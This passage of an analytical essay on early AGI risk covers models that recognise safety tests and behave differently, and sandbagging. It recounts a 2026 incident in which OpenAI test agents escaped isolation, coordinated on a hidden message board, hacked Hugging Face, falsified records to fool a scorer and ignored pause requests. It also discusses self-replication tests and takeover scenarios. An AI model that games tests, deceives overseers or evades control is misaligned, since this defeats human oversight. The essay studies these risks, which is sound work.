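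Such remarks became more common during training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80%, according to Anthropic figures cited by Li and colleagues. In a September 2025 study by OpenAI and the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, it rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that this study found a large increase after training for capability alone. This suggests that a developer can produce this awareness without trying to.

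A model that makes no such remarks may still have recognised the test. Heidari and colleagues studied six openly available models using 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. From these pairs they derived a direction in each model's internal activity. In all six, this direction separated unfamiliar test questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet the judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show awareness.

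The system cards of 2026, in which companies publish their test results for a new model, show awareness still rising. Anthropic had an investigator examine the internals of its models during automated audits, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level:

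| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Other developers report the same trend with less detail. OpenAI states in its card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that awareness was also much higher in Google's new model, with mixed evidence about its effects. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can detect such tests too.

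### Do they behave better when they recognise one?

A model that recognises a test might behave better, worse or much the same. Anthropic's 43% figure looks alarming, but cheema objects that the card gives almost no information about the direction or size of any such change.

The clearest recent case of better behaviour comes from a small outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice told it, in one added line, that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. But the result gives some idea of what Anthropic's figure could mean, because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying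 model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

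The models' guesses about the purpose of the test offer an explanation. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompt to tell the models only that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Naming the right or wrong purpose, however, shifted results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases match real ones only approximately, but the prompt experiment doesn't depend on that match.

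Other results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that compared models' compliance across contexts and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Heidari and colleagues cite one experiment in which voiced awareness of being tested had little effect on open models and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. They also cite the finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that reasoning about tests reduced covert misbehaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. It refused to help with a terrorist plot in an ordinary conversation, but they could get it to comply by saying they would grade it.

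Models might also hide what they can do. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to avoid closer monitoring. A developer could then misjudge both how safe and how capable its model is.

### How far off could a measured failure rate be?

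Let *f* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *r* its failure rate in those tests, and *u* its failure rate when it doesn't think it is in a test. The developer measures

*m* = *f r* + (1 − *f*) *u*

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its real failure rate is *u*, so the test understates it by *f*(*u* − *r*). peralice's figures for Fable 5.2 can stand in for the two rates, with *u* at 34% and *r* at 7%:

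| Share of tests recognised | Measured failure rate | Real rate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 20.5% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 9.7% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 7% | 4.9 |

A high recognition rate distorts the measurement only slightly if the model behaves almost the same when it recognises a test. With Fable 5.1's rates of 57% and 53%, for example, a model that recognised 90% of tests would have a measured rate of 53.4%, which is nearly right. The 34% may be too low, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test in some of the attempts without the extra line.

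Models also suspect tests during real use. If they do so in a share *g* of real cases, the gap between the real and measured rates becomes (*f* − *g*)(*u* − *r*). The midpoints of the ranges Infobae reports are about 70% for *f* and 14% for *g*. With Fable 5.2's failure rates, these give a gap of about 15 points, though this is only an illustration because the numbers come from different companies' models. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, *r* was probably larger than *u*, which makes the gap negative and means the test overstated the danger.

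Rare failures are the hardest to catch when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model does something disastrous in 1% of real opportunities, never does it in a test it recognises, and recognises 99% of tests. A developer would see one failure in about 10,000 tests, instead of one in 100, so a few hundred clean results would be very little evidence of safety. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator has already declined to give a formal alignment assessment of an Anthropic model because the model mentioned being in a test so often.

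### Is this only pattern matching?

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that models understand their situation. Benchmark questions have a recognisable style, and models have been trained on many of them. A model could learn to associate tidy, puzzle-like prompts with the word "test" without understanding who is testing it or why.

Some evidence suggests that models use a crude rule to detect tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a study of 37 open models in which detection varied largely with the format of the benchmark. They also cite a second paper, which warns that format can mislead researchers who look for awareness inside a model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, every judge model rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by other models. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although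 it should have explained none. The models also guessed "test" too often, which is further evidence of a crude rule.

Larger models seem to rely less on such rules. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that as models get larger, their awareness of being evaluated depends less on format and more on context. Hsu and Arnesen's results are also hard to explain by format alone, since the models' behaviour depended on what they thought the test was for. Heidari and colleagues mention a more striking case from a benchmark of 1,266 difficult search problems. Twice, after failing to find an answer by legitimate means, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was in and obtained the answer key. It tried to do this 16 more times and failed. This requires a model to connect being tested with the existence of an answer key, although Opus 4.6 did so in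 very few of the problems.

A better experiment would vary how a task looks independently of whether it is a test. Researchers could format real requests like benchmark questions and make tests as messy as real requests. A model that only matched patterns would judge by the formatting, while one that understood its situation would look for other evidence, such as whether its actions had lasting effects, and revise its judgment when that evidence changed. The tests would have to be new, so that the model couldn't remember them from training.

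Whether early AGI systems would understand their situation matters more for Cotra's argument than for the developer's measurements. A system that only matches patterns can still make a failure rate wrong in the way the formula describes. But it wouldn't wait for a moment when people had lost control, because it has no idea how much control they have. The evidence from late 2026 suggests that the strongest models do more than match patterns, at least some of the time. There is much less evidence that they keep track of human control over long periods.

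### Could developers avoid it?

A developer could try to filter its training data so that the model learns little about AI testing. The evidence for doing so is indirect and comes from an experiment, cited by Heidari and colleagues, that trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test, so removing such documents might make scores more accurate. But filtering would work best against memorised benchmarks and worst against clues in the task itself, which seem to matter more as models grow. It could also make the model much less useful. For example, a company that wants a model to do AI research can hardly keep it from learning how people train and test AI models.

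Another approach is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. In a technique called steering, researchers find the internal direction that separates tests from real use and push the model's activity towards real use while it works. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering reduced how often a model added certain labels to its code, which other researchers had trained it to do only during evaluations. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misbehaviour more likely in some tests designed to tempt it, so the ordinary results of those tests had probably understated its tendency to misbehave.

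Suppressing a model's awareness has so far been more useful for checking tests than for building products. Steering can damage a model, and one that Heidari and colleagues tested began returning empty answers when the steering was strong. If a steered model misbehaves more, researchers have to check that steering removed its awareness and didn't only impair its judgment. To deploy an unaware system, a developer would also have to keep steering it during real work, when the system needs to know its circumstances.

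Anthropic accepts awareness and tries to make it harmless. In its published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, it asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In the formula, this means making *r* equal to *u*, so that *f* no longer matters. peralice's experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 was further from this goal than Fable 5.1, even though it cheated less overall. Adding a line about testing is an easy way to check for a difference in behaviour, but a model that recognised the check could pass it too.

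The remaining option is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. For agent tasks, a second model simulates the tools' replies. The company admits that mistakes in these replies can reveal the simulation, and that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Li and colleagues also tested replacing the last messages of a real conversation with a new model's own, and found that the original model's style still affected the scores even after they replaced nine messages. Realistic tests can still be useful for comparing models, since OpenAI found that models that did better in its warning test also tended to do better in real use.

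Some tests will look suspicious to a model however well a developer builds them. The UK AI Security Institute compares its test scenarios with its own staff's use of a coding agent, to separate signs of a test in the environment from signs in the task. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do. A model suddenly put in charge of such work therefore has good reason to suspect a test. This clue will disappear once companies routinely give models that work, but by then a failure that testing missed would do much more harm.

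## Could early AGI systems threaten humanity?

A model that understands its situation isn't a threat to humanity for that reason alone. Early AGI systems would also need:

1. aims that conflict with what people want
2. a way to keep running when their developer tries to stop them
3. resources, such as computing power, money and human helpers
4. enough strength to overcome the people, and the other AI systems, that oppose them

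An AI system could come into conflict with people without hating them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that a system may seek resources or freedom of action simply because they help it finish a task, though this depends on the system and the limits people place on it. They also distinguish three outcomes that people often confuse: extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose their influence over the future.

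Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to argue for. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so the argument has to explain why no group anywhere would survive and recover. Disempowerment doesn't require a disaster, since it could begin with people handing more and more decisions to AI systems. Evidence that AI could cause great damage therefore supports only part of the argument for any of these outcomes.

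### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems with ordinary human ability could overthrow humanity if there were very many copies of them. Many other writers on AI takeover have imagined a system far cleverer than any human. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the systems want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, so he addresses only whether they could succeed.

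It starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies. If training took *C* arithmetic operations and a copy needs *r* operations per second, the number of copies that could run for a year is

*N* = *C* / (*r* × 31.5 million)

where 31.5 million is roughly the number of seconds in a year. Karnofsky sets *C* at 10³⁰ and *r* at 10¹⁴, which gives about 300 million copies. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and do research on running more copies on the same hardware.

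Both inputs are rough guesses, adapted from an earlier report by Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might need. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, and training took a tenth as much, the estimate would fall to about 3 million copies, which is still about the number of people in the US armed forces.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a more recent estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies could do as much work as 10 to 100 million people if nothing held them up, though Amodei notes that the physical world or slow software might.

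The best-documented case of agents working together against their developer's wishes, the incident at OpenAI described below, was far smaller than what Karnofsky had in mind. It involved about 1,200 agents, or one for every 250,000 of the copies in his scenario. Those were only the agents in one set of tests, so the figure doesn't show how many OpenAI could run.

Copies of an AI model also aren't quite equivalent to the same number of people. They have the same blind spots, so a trick that works on one may work on all. Extra researchers add little when an experiment takes a month no matter who runs it. And the copies would start out doing assigned work on the developer's own computers, where staff could switch them off.

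Karnofsky doesn't find the off switch very reassuring. He thinks the copies could persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers for them, or could appear to work for the company while using its computers for their own ends. They would need only a modest amount of safe computing power to start with. He also doesn't think running few copies would be enough, because a single copy that got free could multiply as long as anyone can rent large amounts of computing power.

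Karnofsky also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so no single system could dominate. He thinks this is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about technology, but says it fails if the AI systems side with one another against people. It is very doubtful that they would, because a model built by one company has no obvious reason to help a rival's model, and people could use some systems to watch and fight others. Karnofsky's numbers are much less frightening if the copies are divided.

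### Can a model survive on its own?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the abilities a model would need to keep running without its developer. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers across the internet. To do this, it would have to obtain computing power and its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), start a copy and keep it running.

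Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI stresses that the tests took place in controlled, simplified environments. It judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Its report uses results from the third quarter of 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026 models.

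A 60% success rate on parts of a job can mean a much lower rate on the whole. A model with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. Twenty copies would have a 94% chance of at least one success if their attempts were independent, but they wouldn't be. For example, if a server company demands proof of identity that no copy can supply, all twenty will fail for the same reason, and someone may notice the repeated attempts.

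These results are reassuring about the models of 2025, but less so about early AGI. Skilled people routinely rent servers and keep them running. A system that matches skilled people across most cognitive work could probably do the same, so AISI's caveat is stronger evidence that the 2025 models fell short of early AGI than that early AGI would fail at these tasks.

### Attacks on simulated networks

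Breaking into computers is another way to get resources, and it can also disable defences. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test single skills, so AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network.

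AISI estimated that the attack would take people around 20 hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

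With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. The second simulation is better evidence of progress. AISI concluded from the first simulation only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access. A bank or an army would presumably have better defences, and staff who fought back.

The improvement between versions is also a problem for a developer that tests a model once and relies on the result. AISI points out that its view of what the best systems can do can change with later versions of the same model, without any new release.

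### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a difficult benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit security flaws, and had given them weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were meant to work alone and offline, but they found ways to communicate and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

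The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports their findings that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

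The agents' goals were narrower than the scale of the attack suggests. They had already found a way to work out the answer to any task, but they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI says none of this improved their scores. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

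Greenblatt likewise reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Yet more than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications the investigators saw were small, obvious and meant for the automatic scorer, but the same technique could mislead a person reading the record.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and partly to tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This supports the fairly mundane explanation that agents that had learned never to give up met problems they couldn't solve. But real work also includes impossible problems, which a developer can't remove in advance.

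Set against the four requirements, the incident looks like this:

| Requirement | What the agents did | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting aims | Sought high scores by means their developer had forbidden, and sometimes put the group ahead of their own tasks | Their reported motives concerned scores, answers and access, not control over people |
| Persistence | Rebuilt their message board after OpenAI's repairs had wiped it | OpenAI could still stop their runs |
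| Resources | Pooled the computing time of separate runs and used other people's credentials | They ran on computing power that OpenAI supplied |
| Overcoming resistance | Got deep into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July |

The agents' cooperation is the most important new evidence for Karnofsky's argument, because he had assumed that AI systems would cooperate. Without being told to form a group, the agents divided up the work, and some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. OpenAI also found that they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Since every agent came from one company and most ran on one model, their behaviour is weak evidence of whether rival companies' systems would cooperate.

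The independent evidence is most limited on how far the agents could have gone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Greenblatt says the agreement also excluded the full extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

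### Two forecasts

Drawing on the investigation, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier. Those cases typically involved a single agent that altered a test or looked up answers.

That fraction is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale that runs from cheating to takeover, but her reasoning is clearer. She thinks another equally large increase in the number of agents and in their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to try hard to maintain a rogue deployment, a hidden group of agents pursuing its own goals inside an AI company. She expects the best agents to be capable of this within six months.

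From there, the group could draw in newer and stronger models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of the company and the development of later models. By then, governments and armies might depend on those models too. A commenter on her essay pointed out that the six months apply only to the first step.

Cotra's route avoids two of the obstacles in AISI's tests. A group of agents inside the company doesn't have to find computing power or copy itself to an outside server, because the company keeps paying for the computers and building better models. The group does have to stay hidden, and there is little direct evidence about whether agents could do that for months. The July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

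In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm as misaligned as the July agents but more capable could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked devices under one controller. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

He gives two reasons. One is that the July incident showed how misaligned a swarm can be, which is well documented. The other is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. That claim rests on measurements that METR and others treat with caution, and even a correct growth rate wouldn't show that hijacking the whole internet is only a year away.

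Security specialists disagreed about the forecast. Some interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) thought that swarms of agents could already do billions of dollars of damage, because compromising only a few widely used software suppliers would have a global effect. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify replied that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies, and she asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

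Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objected that an AI swarm would be expensive to run. An ordinary botnet runs almost free on the devices it hijacks, but an AI swarm needs models and a great deal of computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the company selling access can see the activity and cut it off, and if it uses a freely available one, somebody has to pay for the computers. This is a good objection to a swarm that runs on hijacked cameras and home routers, which can't run a powerful model. It is weaker against one that steals computing time from data centres, as the July agents in effect did from OpenAI.

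Sabin also points out that those agents were tested without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A released model would have faced more obstacles. But developers use their strongest models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so the July conditions could easily recur inside a company.

Even if Amodei is right, a botnet would not by itself end humanity. His figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is below the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and Carlsmith thought that even damage on that scale would more likely than not stop short of permanent disempowerment. In his forecast, Amodei mainly discusses persistence and resources, and says little about how a swarm would overcome people who can disconnect computers, rebuild networks and arrest human accomplices.

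### Electricity, factories and courts

Data centres need power, cooling and spare parts, and people run the power stations, mines and factories that supply them. Banks can freeze accounts, and courts can seize property. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power matters most here, because a system could devise a brilliant plan and still lack the means to carry it out.

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could threaten humanity by paying or persuading people to act for them, and by operating robots and military equipment remotely. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about such a population. Once the systems had a defended base, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

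The comparison with small countries also suggests a vulnerability, because small countries survive partly by trading, and a base that depended on imported chips and electricity could be blockaded. A reader of Cotra's essay made a similar objection. The reader listed possible routes to takeover, including new weapons, a robot uprising and an independent industrial base, and judged that most wouldn't be available within six months.

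Early AGI systems would also have a reason to keep people alive, because they would depend on human industry. If they killed the workers who maintain the power grid, they would soon lose the electricity they run on. Human extinction therefore seems a much less likely result of early AGI than disempowerment, at least until machines can maintain and replace themselves.

Humanity could be disempowered even while the economy runs normally. If companies, ministries and armies all relied on the same AI systems, people might keep their formal authority but find it very hard to use. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation isn't yet disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, have replacements available and can revise the arrangement. Slow adoption outside the AI companies would help preserve all three.

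### Would a failed attempt be a warning?

The first AGI system with aims that conflict with people's might be too weak to overpower them. It might try anyway, because its developer could soon retrain it or replace it with a model that has different aims. A failed attempt would warn people while they could still respond.

Suppose the system's chance of success is *p*, that full success is worth 1 by its own standards, and that failure is worth nothing. Let *w* be the value of waiting, which depends on how likely later systems are to gain control and pursue something it also wants. The system does better by trying now if

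*p* > *w*

A system with a 2% chance of success would try if waiting were worth 1%, but not if it were worth 10%. Real systems needn't calculate this, but the comparison suggests that early attempts are most likely from systems that expect their successors to be very different, or that badly overestimate their chances. If similar training gives successive models similar aims, the weaker ones have less reason to act, so people may get no warning from them.

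Better security lowers *p*, which makes an attempt both less likely to succeed and less likely to happen. A year without attempts could therefore mean either that the systems have no conflicting aims or that they have no good opportunity. Penalising the attempts they catch could mislead developers in the same way, as Carlsmith warned about lying.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks, then join in quickly when they see a chance of winning. People who had seen a few AI systems try and fail might therefore still have little idea how many others would join a promising attempt.

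The July incident shows how a developer can miss warnings, although it wasn't a takeover attempt. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message for others on 12 May, and an internal team noticed both message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this activity was. They made repairs and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on a message board by 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several signs.

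The breach got much more attention than the earlier signs. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", isolated the model and delayed some training. This partly supports Garfinkel's hope that people will react to visible failures, although the reaction came only after agents had broken into another company. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear, since later swarms could hide their activity better and companies could cover up the problem.

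### How far up the ladder?

The strongest systems of late 2026 belong at the test-aware level but have some abilities from the next level up, potentially disempowering. They can cooperate without instructions and break into real networks, but nobody has shown that they can keep themselves running against determined opposition or meet their own needs.

Early AGI could plausibly reach the potentially disempowering level without being vastly superhuman. It would by definition have many of the practical skills that AISI found missing, and a developer could run an enormous number of copies. Whether it reached that level would depend largely on whether the copies acted together against people and how much access their developer had given them.

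## Is there a level that is useful enough and still safe?

A developer could stop before its systems become capable enough that they might disempower people. It would give up little by stopping there if most of the benefit of early AGI comes from systems that people can still control, but if the benefit comes mainly from systems that are already dangerous, it would have to choose between that benefit and safety.

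### Keeping the frontier inside the safety range

The terms capability frontier and safety range come from an essay by Carlsmith, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on in their case against racing. In Carlsmith's model, a developer is safe as long as its frontier stays inside its range. The developer can widen the range through safety research, measure how close the frontier is to the edge of the range, or hold the frontier back.

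Carlsmith compares developing more capable AI to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime that give off poison gas on contact. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, which represents safety research, and a weak flashlight for finding the slime, which represents risk evaluation. They can also stand still, which represents capability restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a test that reveals a dangerous model has little value if a company in a race can neither stop building the model nor withhold it. They note that much of AI safety research consists of such tests. Other methods, such as controlling a model that might be misaligned, work only up to some level of capability, so they also eventually depend on restraint.

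Restraint also gives researchers more time. If racing doubles the pace of progress, they have half as long to study the models at each capability level and use them for safety work. But stronger models are more useful to study and better at assisting with research, so a long pause at a low level could slow safety research too. The best place to pause would be just below the highest capability level that is still safe, which is also where a measurement error does the most harm.

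Carlsmith notes that his model leaves out the many dimensions of capability, the degrees of risk, and the possibility that a developer that could build a system safely will still build it carelessly. Carelessness makes the range of capability that is both useful enough and safe narrower in practice than it would be if everyone did everything right. For example, OpenAI restarted its agent tests in July 2026 despite earlier warning signs.

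### Ngo and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI system could be powerful enough to make the world safe without being extremely dangerous itself. Ngo is an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few developers would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have it, and someone would scale it up until it destroyed the world. The first developers would have to use their system to prevent this, in what he called a pivotal act. To show how powerful the act would have to be, he gave the example of building tiny self-replicating machines to melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips that run AI. He said he had a different, safer act in mind.

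Protecting the world from everyone else's AI is a very high standard for usefulness. A system that designs medicines or writes most of a company's software could be worth a fortune and still do nothing to stop a careless rival. A developer that only wants revenue can therefore stop at a much lower level of capability.

Ngo suggested that the pivotal act could be to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be even more dangerous than building the tiny machines, because the system would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo replied that a system trained mainly to predict the world might understand it much better than people do without the mental machinery to pursue goals in it. An AI trained only to prove theorems, for instance, might far surpass human mathematicians and have no aims outside mathematics.

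Yudkowsky compared building a system that can solve hard intellectual problems but can't get results in the world to building one that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He thought that in both cases the two skills have so much in common that training for one produces the other. He conceded that a system might prove one very hard theorem by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, and that an AGI with the ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, probably wouldn't destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

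Ngo then argued that evolution had hardly selected people for science but had selected them for something like taking over their tribe. He concluded that it should be significantly easier to build an AI with Einstein's ability at science than one with the same ability at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said Ngo would overestimate how far the two abilities could be separated.

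Later evidence partly supports both Ngo and Yudkowsky. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that one of the company's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The model didn't take over anything, so at least some superb intellectual work is possible below the level at which a system could disempower humanity. But Pachocki also writes that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged in the same range of model quality. Yudkowsky's comparison with cars would predict this, although these were general models, not the mathematics-only system Ngo imagined.

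Ngo also said he would be significantly less optimistic if models needed to practise tasks in complex environments through reinforcement learning before they could learn to reason. Developers now use a lot of such training, and OpenAI partly blamed it for the July attack. But Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text and that later training mainly brings it out. If he is right, Ngo's hope of separating understanding from the pursuit of goals is still reasonable, but developers are choosing to combine them.

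### Intelligence without aims

The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world but not act in it (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part produces theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to speed up science, to check an AI agent's planned actions and block dangerous ones, or to research stronger AI more safely.

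In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want a system with a great deal of intelligence, few affordances and no goals of its own. To achieve this, they change both the training data and the training signal.

The training data would attribute statements to their sources. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. A model trained on attributed statements can learn what people claim, and why, without adopting their beliefs or aims.

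Fornasiere and colleagues propose a training signal that never depends on what happens as a result of the system's answers. If a system predicted a 90% chance that a bank would fail, customers could withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for being right could therefore learn to cause bank runs. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask how likely the bank would be to fail if the system gave each of several possible answers. They admit that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

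They call this property consequence invariance. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a predictor *Q* has it if

*Q* = *σQ*

for every allowed transformation *σ* that shuffles consequences while everything else stays equal. In other words, the predictor gives the same answers whichever outcomes they would lead to. The paper's safety argument also assumes that training won't happen to select one of the rare dangerous predictors. Consequence invariance makes this more plausible, because training gets no direct signal that would favour them.

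LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, concludes from the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, and that training penalises the inaccuracy this would involve. If that is right, there would be no trade-off between accuracy and safety. In Carlsmith's model, the safety range would grow along with the frontier, and the risk of hidden goals would give a developer no reason to stop at a particular level of capability.

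LawZero says this is a formal argument resting on assumptions, not a guarantee. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the predictor. Agents are the most serious gap because AI companies want them for research. A program could repeatedly query the predictor for the next step most likely to achieve some goal and carry it out. The combination would pursue the goal even if the predictor itself had no goals. LawZero proposes handling actions in separate code that people can audit, with a guardrail that withholds risky answers, but another developer could leave the guardrail out.

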